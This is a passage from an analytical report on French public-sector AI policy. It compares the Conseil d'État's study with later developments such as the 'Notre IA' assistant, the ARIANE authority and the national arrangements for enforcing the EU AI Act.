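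Some obstacles were cultural. Officials often saw data policy as an extra duty imposed by outsiders, feared that publication would expose their work to criticism, or had a habit of secrecy. They also had little incentive to improve their data when private companies could reuse it for free and keep the profits. The Conseil d'État wanted to show officials successful AI systems that depended on good public data.

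Other problems were technical. Administrations used different formats and definitions, and often left their data undocumented. The Conseil d'État wanted the law to make open formats the rule, with exceptions only where no open format met most of the administration's needs. New public systems would also have to let other software collect their most valuable data automatically.

Unless a specific law said otherwise, an administration had no more right to another's data than a member of the public had. It could request documents, but not the data themselves. The Conseil d'État proposed a right to request data as well. An administration could then refuse to share legally protected information only if the harm outweighed the public interest, although the law might exempt the most sensitive secrets, such as those of national defence. For data needed to train public AI, the Conseil d'État suggested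 going further, perhaps as an experiment. The law would presume that sharing is justified unless the administration holding the data showed why confidentiality should prevail. Only specially authorised staff could handle the data, and the system would record everything they did.

The Conseil d'État also thought that officials sometimes exaggerated what the GDPR forbids. The rule on data minimisation, for example, requires an administration to use no more data than it needs for its purpose, not as little as possible. Nor does an administration have to prove that it could not achieve its aim in any other way.

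The most important rule for AI is purpose limitation, because administrations usually collected their data for another purpose. The GDPR forbids a new use that is "incompatible" with the original purpose. To decide whether a use is compatible, an administration considers how closely the two purposes are related, what people could reasonably expect, how sensitive the data are, what the consequences might be and which safeguards apply. Pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, is a common safeguard.

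The Conseil d'État considered that if people gave their data voluntarily and it was coded, using it to improve the diagnosis of their disease would normally be compatible with the purpose for which it was collected. It would normally be incompatible to take sensitive data that people had to provide, with their names attached, and use it to build a system in an unrelated field that could make decisions against them. In doubtful cases between these extremes, the administration could train the model in a secure environment under the CNIL's control.

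This reading relies on a distinction between training a system and using it. The Conseil d'État reasoned that training has no direct consequences for the people in the data until an administration puts the system into service. But the data can be stolen as soon as another administration has a copy. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, told the Assemblée nationale that stolen files which seem harmless individually can become dangerous when attackers combine them.

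People also have little choice about giving information to a tax or benefits office. The Conseil d'État recognised this and asked whether they would naturally approve of the new use. It is hard to assume that benefit claimants would agree to help train a system that selects claimants for checks. If the law presumes that sharing is justified, only another administration can object, and it may have little reason to defend the people concerned. Secure environments reduce the risk of theft but do not solve this problem. The Constitution also limits data sharing. In July 2021 the Conseil constitutionnel struck down provisions that let any administration pass useful information to the intelligence services.

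Data sharing was still a weakness in 2026, when Letier and colleagues called for new rules to encourage it and to identify sensitive data and uses. According to Xinhua's *La France va doter ses agents publics d'un outil d'IA "souverain" (PM)* (2026), the government plans a public AI platform to make demographic, economic, geographic and administrative data easier for researchers, businesses and public bodies to use.

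### Computing and strategic autonomy

Officials repeatedly told the Conseil d'État in interviews that they could not take AI seriously while their staff lacked decent computers, software and remote access. The Conseil agreed that these came first, but did not want to delay all AI projects until every office had them.

The Conseil d'État also wanted administrations to share software and data instead of paying for the same thing several times. For example, the mapping institute, the tax directorate and the agency that pays farm subsidies all need aerial or satellite images. Funding often covered a proof of concept but not the costly work of putting a system into general use, so money spent on a successful trial could still be wasted. France had several public supercomputers, but they were falling behind foreign ones. The Conseil d'État recommended sharing investment in large-scale computing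 with other EU countries and with companies.

The Conseil d'État regarded complete technological independence as illusory and even harmful. It said France should instead choose its dependencies, be able to end them and limit the damage they could cause, trusting its European partners more than others. American law can require a company to hand over data it holds abroad, so storing data on servers in France is not enough to protect them. The Conseil d'État therefore thought it legitimate to admit only bidders wholly subject to EU law if two conditions applied: the administration needed complete control of its data because they were sensitive and valuable, as in health or national security, and it could rule out the risk of finding no suitable bidder. Contracts should also say how suppliers may reuse public data, let the administration check that they comply, and require them to destroy the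 data when the contract ends.

The national health data platform, which gives researchers access to medical records, shows that a right to leave a supplier is of limited use if leaving takes years. A Microsoft subsidiary hosted it in the Netherlands. In October 2020 the Conseil d'État's urgent-applications judge accepted that American authorities might request the data, but refused to suspend the platform, partly because researchers needed it during the Covid-19 epidemic. The platform chose a French replacement, Scaleway, only in April 2026, and the move should finish between late 2026 and early 2027.

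The state has since adopted much of this approach. A 2024 law protects the state's sensitive data when the state uses private cloud services, and the government issued the implementing decree in April 2026. A bill discussed in the Assemblée nationale would extend the rules to local authorities. The February 2026 circular takes a view of sovereignty close to the study's. A DINUM official said at another Assemblée nationale hearing that the circular defines sovereignty as the ability to act autonomously by controlling technological dependencies.

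Amiel said that 62 per cent of public spending on cloud computing in 2025 went to "sovereign" services, meaning those under French or European control. But 90 per cent of the state's spending on office software still went to suppliers outside Europe, mainly Microsoft. An inquiry committee of the Sénat, the upper house of Parliament, concluded that the state had failed to use procurement to protect public data from large technology companies.

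### The 2026 plan and general-purpose models

On 16 June 2026 the government launched a plan for AI in public services. According to Clubic's *L'État dévoile comment il compte utiliser l'IA pour simplifier tous vos courriers* (2026), the plan is called "Notre IA" ("Our AI") and aims to modernise the administration and end its dependence on large technology companies. Its main tool is Assistant IA, a chatbot that can also transcribe, analyse documents and draft text. It uses models from the French company Mistral AI and runs on servers owned by Outscale, a French cloud provider. According to Boursorama's *Fonction publique* (2026), the government opened it to about a million state employees after testing it with 10,000 for several months.

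Imperatrice (2026) reported in *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* that the state also barred its employees from using foreign AI tools such as ChatGPT, to protect sensitive data. However, DINUM's doctrine on software development allows some commercial tools.

The Prime Minister announced €655 million for AI on the same day. *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot* (Stanciuc, 2026) included the assistant in this sum, but the money comes from the investment programme France 2030 and, Xinhua reported, will support infrastructure, computing, research, companies and industry. Most of it is therefore economic policy, which may benefit administrations only indirectly. Their own AI budgets have been far smaller. Letier and colleagues found that between 2023 and 2025 DINUM had committed €8.7 million to AI, the ministries €26.2 million and France Travail €18.7 million.

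The state can also spend far less than it announces. The Cour des comptes (2025) found that the second phase of the national AI strategy had a budget a third smaller than first announced, and that the state had used only 35 per cent of that reduced budget by 30 June 2025. The strategy's planners had not foreseen generative AI and had to move money to it later.

The study mostly assumed that an administration would train a model on its own data for a particular task, although it mentioned large pre-trained models. One of its main examples was PIAF, a project in which 700 volunteers produced 9,500 question-and-answer pairs so that DINUM's AI team could train a system to answer questions in French. A general-purpose model can now do this without such a collection, although the pairs would still be useful for testing it.

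Administrations still need their own data and specialists for predictive systems, such as those that select tax audits. For work with documents, they need fewer people to train models and more people to connect models to existing software, test their answers and supervise suppliers. The study's advice on in-house skills therefore still holds, but its minimum team has the wrong mix of people for many current projects. Recurring costs also remain, because usage fees or hosting charges replace some of the cost of retraining.

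Sharing tools has become more important because most employees can use the same assistant. Letier and colleagues nevertheless found ministries developing similar general-purpose tools separately. They recommended that the state share graphics processors and hosting, with funding planned over several years. The Conseil d'État mainly considered the computing power needed to design models, but a chatbot for a million people needs enough capacity to answer them every day.

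The arguments about data have changed most. An administration that buys a trained model has less need to collect millions of personal records from other offices. But an employee who wants help with a claimant's file has to let the model read it. The Conseil d'État's reasoning that training does not directly affect anyone does not cover this use, because the administration is using the data to deal with a particular person. Rules on who may open which file, and on what data the supplier may keep, therefore matter more than rules on training data.

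### French tools or the best tools

Another reason to use French tools, besides privacy, is that a foreign supplier can raise its prices sharply or stop a service because its government imposes sanctions. Amiel cited American sanctions against a judge of the International Criminal Court as a warning, and argued that the state should not create a new dependence in AI while it is still trying to end its old ones in office software. In reply to a question from Albertini (2026), a deputy, the government said that it was replacing the American company Palantir with the French firm ChapsVision at the domestic intelligence agency. Paying more or accepting a weaker product is easier to justify for intelligence work than for drafting routine letters.

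The argument for using the best available tools is that weaker ones harm public employees and the people they serve. If a foreign model makes fewer mistakes or saves more time, banning it makes the service worse. The ban may also fail, because employees can use the model on their personal phones. Amiel himself said he feared offering tools nobody would use, and that state tools must perform as well as those employees use at home. French suppliers may find this difficult. CIANum's *Souveraineté numérique*, a report by the government's advisory council on AI and digital affairs, finds that companies offering sovereign technology struggle to grow large enough and lack coordination.

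The government hopes to strengthen these companies through a pact with the digital industry, signed on 10 September 2026. According to numerique.gouv.fr's *Pacte Numérique et IA*, DINUM will lead the pact for an initial three years, identify what the state needs, and help test and deploy French and European products. The first working groups cover office software, AI tools that test computer systems for weaknesses, and software that protects critical infrastructure. Members must have their headquarters and industrial capacity in France and must not be subject to foreign laws that apply beyond their own borders. These conditions are narrower than the study's idea of admitting any bidder wholly subject to EU law, but members get no privileged access to state contracts.

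The Conseil d'État accepted that better performance can justify some dependence on foreign suppliers. Its approach would support strict limits for medical records, tax files and police work, and more freedom for tasks that use only public information. A blanket ban on foreign tools is simpler to explain and enforce, and doesn't rely on each employee to judge what is sensitive, but it is hard to justify for harmless tasks if the French tool is much worse.

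Using a French model on French servers reduces the legal risk, though France still depends on foreign chips. It also makes the state dependent on Mistral and Outscale. Letier and colleagues recommended standard contract clauses that let administrations change suppliers and keep control of their data and skills. Changing suppliers could be easier with general-purpose models than with custom systems, if the state controls the software around the model and has its own tests to compare a replacement with the current model.

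## Who should steer and regulate public AI

To share tools, staff and advice, administrations need someone to provide them and need to know where to ask. In 2022 several French bodies did part of this work, but the Conseil d'État found that none was large enough. It proposed strengthening them and making the CNIL, the data protection authority, the regulator of AI.

### The bodies in charge in 2022

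| Body | Role in public AI | Means in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| National AI coordinator | Led the national AI strategy, both public and private | One deputy and no team |
| Etalab, within DINUM | Ran the state's data policy and helped administrations with AI projects | 28 staff, 4 of them working on AI |
| DITP, the public transformation directorate | Funded reforms and lent experts | More than 80 experts and consultants, for reforms of every kind |
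| ANCT, the agency that supports local authorities | Helped local authorities develop digital services | €30 million, with AI still a minor activity |

The coordinator worked at the economy ministry but took his instructions from the Prime Minister. He chaired a monthly meeting of the ministries' AI correspondents, which Etalab's AI team also attended. DINUM's director could oppose state computing projects worth more than €9 million, but few AI projects were that large. The finance ministry's AI systems, for example, cost less than €2 million on average.

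The Conseil d'État saw some merit in this arrangement. A separate ministry or directorate would have cut AI off from the rest of the state's digital policy. The arrangement also kept public AI close to private AI, which relies on similar systems and often the same suppliers. And a large central body would have taken scarce specialists away from the administrations that needed them.

Nobody had formally divided the work of steering and regulating public AI, and many people interviewed for the Conseil d'État's study didn't know whom to approach about an AI project. France's strategy was also unclear from abroad. In a study, the European Commission credited France with only 4 of the 17 measures that make up a complete strategy for public AI, compared with 14 for Estonia. The Conseil d'État replied that the Commission had missed some French measures, and took this as a sign that France publicised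 them badly.

### Support without central control

The Conseil d'État wanted Etalab to become a resource centre for all public bodies, including local authorities, and to lend them staff. Its AI engineers could divide their time between Etalab and projects elsewhere, as engineers at the national health data platform did, spending about 80 per cent of it on projects. If Etalab received a legal mandate and enough money, the government could turn it into a *service à compétence nationale*, a type of state body that does operational work for the whole country.

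The coordinator would become the central figure in public AI strategy, with a team of at most ten, coordinating the AI staff of DINUM, the DITP and the ANCT and redirecting administrations whose problems did not need innovative AI. Because the post affects people's rights and the economy, the President would appoint the coordinator only after committees of both houses of Parliament had given an opinion. A minister for digital affairs would take political charge and report to both the economy minister and the minister for state reform.

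The Conseil d'État thought a central body could not set operational priorities for so many services, and preferred to let one ministry or agency lead a shared project in its own field. Ministries would also remain free to organise their own AI work. Each already had an official in charge of data, algorithms and source code, but most of these officials also had another job, and they had received no extra money to carry out their plans. The study suggested that ministries pool part of their innovation budgets, make projects compete for the money and support the best ones for longer.

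Public bodies that answered the study's questionnaire, especially large urban authorities, wanted above all to know which projects elsewhere had worked or failed, who had paid for them and which partners had helped. The Conseil d'État wanted the state to publish a map of innovative uses, and praised a plan by France urbaine, an association of large cities, for a library of local AI projects and code. The coordinator would also run a forum with local authorities' associations.

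### A common method for projects

The study also proposed a practical guide, which DINUM would write with people who work on public AI. An administration would start by defining the problem and the lowest performance it could accept. It would then decide whether the software should do the whole task or only help an employee. The choice would depend on how often the task comes up, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether employees enjoy the work or learn from it.

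The project team would include at least one person from the service that will use the system, a data scientist, a developer and someone from the digital directorate. Before building anything, the team would check whether the law allows the system or requires a specific legal basis for it. The team would also involve future users from the start. According to the Conseil d'État, several promising public systems failed because their teams treated them as purely technical projects.

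The team would next choose a technique. Hand-written rules suit tasks with clear instructions, and cases where a mistake would be serious or the administration must be able to explain the result fully. Machine learning suits text, speech, images and predictions that depend on many factors. Once the system is in service, the administration would test it regularly and collect comments from staff and the public. Even a team that buys a general-purpose model has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable and count the mistakes the model makes.

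### The 2026 coordination report

Four years later, in an April 2026 report, Letier and fellow inspectors found much the same weakness on a larger scale. They concluded that national steering did not encourage administrations to share, and that each one innovated with whatever money and skills it had. Digital directorates still ran most AI projects. The senior managers responsible for a whole policy, who could change procedures and jobs along with the software, were not always involved. The inspectors warned of a "cemetery" of proofs of concept, trials that never lead to a working service.

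France still had no complete register of public AI. DINUM's count of AI products in central government was not exhaustive, and some ministries had fuller lists of their own. Letier and colleagues recommended that each administration keep an up-to-date map of its projects and make it available. Responsibility would fall to ministries' general secretariats for central government, to the national funds for social security, and to associations of elected officials for local authorities. The maps would help administrations find existing tools and avoid duplicating them. Citizens who want to know which systems affect them would need different information, such as what each system decides and which data it uses.

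The inspectors wanted the centre to provide a secure general assistant for all public employees and shared tools for ministries' purchasing, legal work and human resources. Each administration would develop specialised tools for its own work, such as fighting fraud. This resembles the most promising strategies the inspectors found in companies, which combine central steering with decentralised implementation.

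### ARIANE

The government has chosen a stronger central authority than the Conseil d'État proposed. A decree of 26 November 2026 replaces DINUM with ARIANE from 1 January 2027. ARIANE reports to the Prime Minister and draws up the technical doctrine for the state's digital technology and AI. SFEIR's *Ariane succède à la DINUM* (2026), an article by an IT consultancy, explains that ARIANE's main new power is to make state services use the tools it provides. Its full title, "reference authority for the state's artificial intelligence and digital technology", sounds more like a regulator's. Telecompaper's *French govt establishes new authority for AI and digital systems* lists better shared services and less waste among its aims.

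ARIANE's director will publish a list of shared infrastructure and services, which state services must use for any need the list covers. A ministry that wants to use something else must apply for an exemption and give reasons. According to SFEIR, it must show that the shared tool does not meet its requirements for security, confidentiality or availability. Any exemption is temporary, and the director may attach a plan for moving to the shared tool.

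Ministries built their own assistants, such as GenIAl, MIrAI and PIAG, while sharing was voluntary, and an obligation should reduce this duplication. But quality is not among the three grounds for an exemption, so a ministry may have to adopt a shared assistant that is secure and available but gives worse answers than its own. The director will also judge complaints about tools that his own organisation supplies, and will have little reason to agree that they are inadequate. Much depends on the list, which did not exist when the decree came out, because compulsory sharing is easier to defend for a general assistant than for software that helps tax inspectors or doctors.

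The obligation covers only state services, so it does not directly help local authorities, which the Conseil d'État had hoped a stronger Etalab would support. Letier and colleagues found that these authorities lack staff, training and reliable data, and need to share more with each other.

Responsibility at the top also remains divided. Another new directorate, for transformation and public services, takes over part of DINUM's work. The economy ministry has its own new directorate for AI and digital affairs, which Delpech (2026), in *Création de la « Direction de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique »*, mocked as the French art of bureaucratising innovation. According to the Assemblée nationale's record of a hearing in May 2026, the minister for AI and digital affairs reports only to the economy minister, although the study had proposed reporting to the minister for state reform as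 well. Separate bodies for public and private AI are defensible because improving administration and supporting industry are different aims. But these aims can conflict, for instance when a French product would help industry but serve employees less well, and only the Prime Minister has authority over both sides.

### Ethics and public participation

The Conseil d'État recommended reserving dedicated ethics committees for the most sensitive high-risk AI systems. There were too few qualified people to staff a committee for every system, and having so many committees would lead to conflicting advice. For other systems, the project team and the administration's data protection officer would watch for ethical problems. Each ministry and large local authority would also have a panel, including members from outside the administration, to advise on risks and on uses that people would not accept.

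The study relied on the opinions of a pilot digital ethics committee that the national bioethics committee had set up. The government made a digital ethics committee permanent in 2024. Its members include one from the Conseil d'État and one proposed by the national ombudsman for rights.

Expert advice does not give the people affected by public AI a say in it, and the Conseil d'État argued that individual rights are not enough to do so. A person who challenges a decision can have her own case corrected, but only if she knows that something went wrong and has the time and skill to pursue it. Data protection rights do not help if a system uses no personal data, even when it makes important decisions. For example, a program that decides which roads a city repairs first could neglect poor districts without using personal data.

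The Conseil d'État wanted users, associations and unions to take part in designing, criticising and correcting systems. It pointed to existing examples, such as hospital user committees, the local committees that inform residents about environmental risks, and the committees that review medical research on people. Administrations could also set up permanent mediation or let users request an inspection of a system. The Conseil d'État left Parliament and the administration to decide how this would work, and did not say what should happen when participants oppose a system that the administration wants to keep.

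Citizen participation is still limited in practice. Letier and colleagues write that local authorities are gradually trying it out. The Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, the government's advisory council, promised to hold an online public consultation on its work programme. Such a consultation lets people comment on national priorities, but it gives benefit claimants no influence over the software that handles their files.

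### The case for the CNIL

The draft AI Act required each EU country to name a national supervisor to enforce the rules, serve as the single contact point for the European Commission and represent the country on a European AI board. The supervisor could be a department of a ministry, as long as it worked objectively and impartially. The Conseil d'État recommended the CNIL for this role, provided the government profoundly transformed it.

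The Conseil d'État's main argument against a separate AI authority was that AI and data protection overlap. Many AI systems process personal data, so a separate authority would often examine the same systems as the CNIL. The two might interpret the rules differently or punish the same conduct twice. A new authority would also need its own premises and support staff. The draft EU AI Act gave the job of supervising AI in the EU's own institutions to their data protection supervisor.

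The Conseil d'État saw the CNIL as the head of a network in which regulators of energy, telecoms, finance and other sectors would help to supervise AI in their own fields. These regulators might help to accredit the organisations that certify high-risk systems, or propose penalties. Existing supervisors of medical devices and other products with their own safety rules would keep that role and check the AI along with the rest of the product.

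The CNIL's transformation would begin with more money and staff. It was one of the smallest data protection authorities in Europe relative to its country's size, and had gained only 25 posts in 2022. The United Kingdom had doubled its authority's staff when the GDPR took effect, even though it was about to leave the EU. The Conseil d'État wanted most of the CNIL's new resources to go to advice and compliance support rather than authorisations, inspections and penalties. Many administrations had asked for this, and some complained that the CNIL got involved too late or was too rigid, causing projects to be delayed or abandoned.

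AI specialists and more people from the innovation sector would also join the CNIL's governing board, so that supporters of new technology and defenders of individual rights would settle their differences inside one institution. The CNIL might take a new name to show that its role was no longer only to protect against threats.

### Objections to a single regulator

An authority that helps an administration design a system may find it hard to condemn that system later. If the CNIL had advised on a scoring algorithm, a claimant who complained about it would be asking the CNIL to criticise its own advice. The proposed board would make this worse, because it would weigh innovation against rights before the public saw any decision. If a separate body promoted innovation, the CNIL could defend data protection without compromise, and the government or the courts would settle the conflict publicly.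 Most of the Conseil d'État's changes would strengthen the promotion of innovation, although it insisted that data protection would not take second place.

Part of this objection has a good answer. Early advice can prevent harm that a penalty only punishes afterwards, and an administration that fears the CNIL may avoid asking for help. The CNIL could also keep its advisers apart from its inspectors, which would matter more than who sits on the board, but the study did not propose this.

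Money is a more practical problem. Before the 2026 budget, the Sénat noted that the government was freezing the resources of independent authorities in the budget programme that funds the CNIL, although their duties were growing. If the CNIL had more work but no more money, it would have to neglect some of its duties, probably inspections, given the study's priorities. Expertise is also scarce. Knowledge of data protection does not help much in judging whether software can safely run an electricity network, so the CNIL would depend heavily on the sector regulators.

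The CNIL favoured the role. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which includes the CNIL, called for data protection authorities to supervise the AI Act. The CNIL set up an AI department in January 2023 and later that year began a programme of advice for AI projects in public services. It thus took on part of the supporting role the study recommended for it, without waiting for a new mandate.

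### The AI Act in France

Under a plan the government published in September 2025, subject to Parliament's approval, the economy ministry's directorate for competition and consumer protection (DGCCRF), rather than the CNIL, would coordinate the supervisors and act as the single contact point. The CNIL would supervise many of the most sensitive uses, including policing, migration control and recruitment, and other regulators would cover their own sectors. The state's cybersecurity agency and a central team of data specialists would give them technical help.

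This keeps the study's idea of a network but puts a ministry department, the DGCCRF, at its centre. The DGCCRF has long experience of checking products, which suits a law that treats AI systems much like products. It is less independent than the CNIL, which is a drawback when the state uses the system. The final AI Act limits this problem by requiring a data protection authority, or a body that meets the same conditions of independence, to supervise high-risk AI in areas such as policing and migration. Administrations do not get the single regulator that the Conseil d'État proposed, since a system may fall under the CNIL for its data and under another authority for the AI Act.

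For most kinds of high-risk system, the draft AI Act would have an administration that built its own system assess for itself whether the system complied. The Conseil d'État wanted the Act to let administrations choose an outside certifier instead. Outside certification would usually cost more, but it would give the public more confidence and the administration a stronger position in court. France had an advantage because its national testing laboratory, the LNE, already had a team that evaluated AI systems.

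The Conseil d'État expected the EU to adopt the AI Act within two to three years and the Act's obligations to take effect within four to five. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, a little over two years after the study, as predicted. The bans on certain uses applied from February 2025, sooner than predicted. Most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, within the predicted period, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. For uses such as policing and public benefits, they would then apply by December 2027 at the latest, more than five and a half years after the study.

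The Act also requires public authorities to register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database, which would give France a partial public register. The Act sets a later deadline, August 2030, for high-risk systems that public authorities already use when the rules begin to apply.
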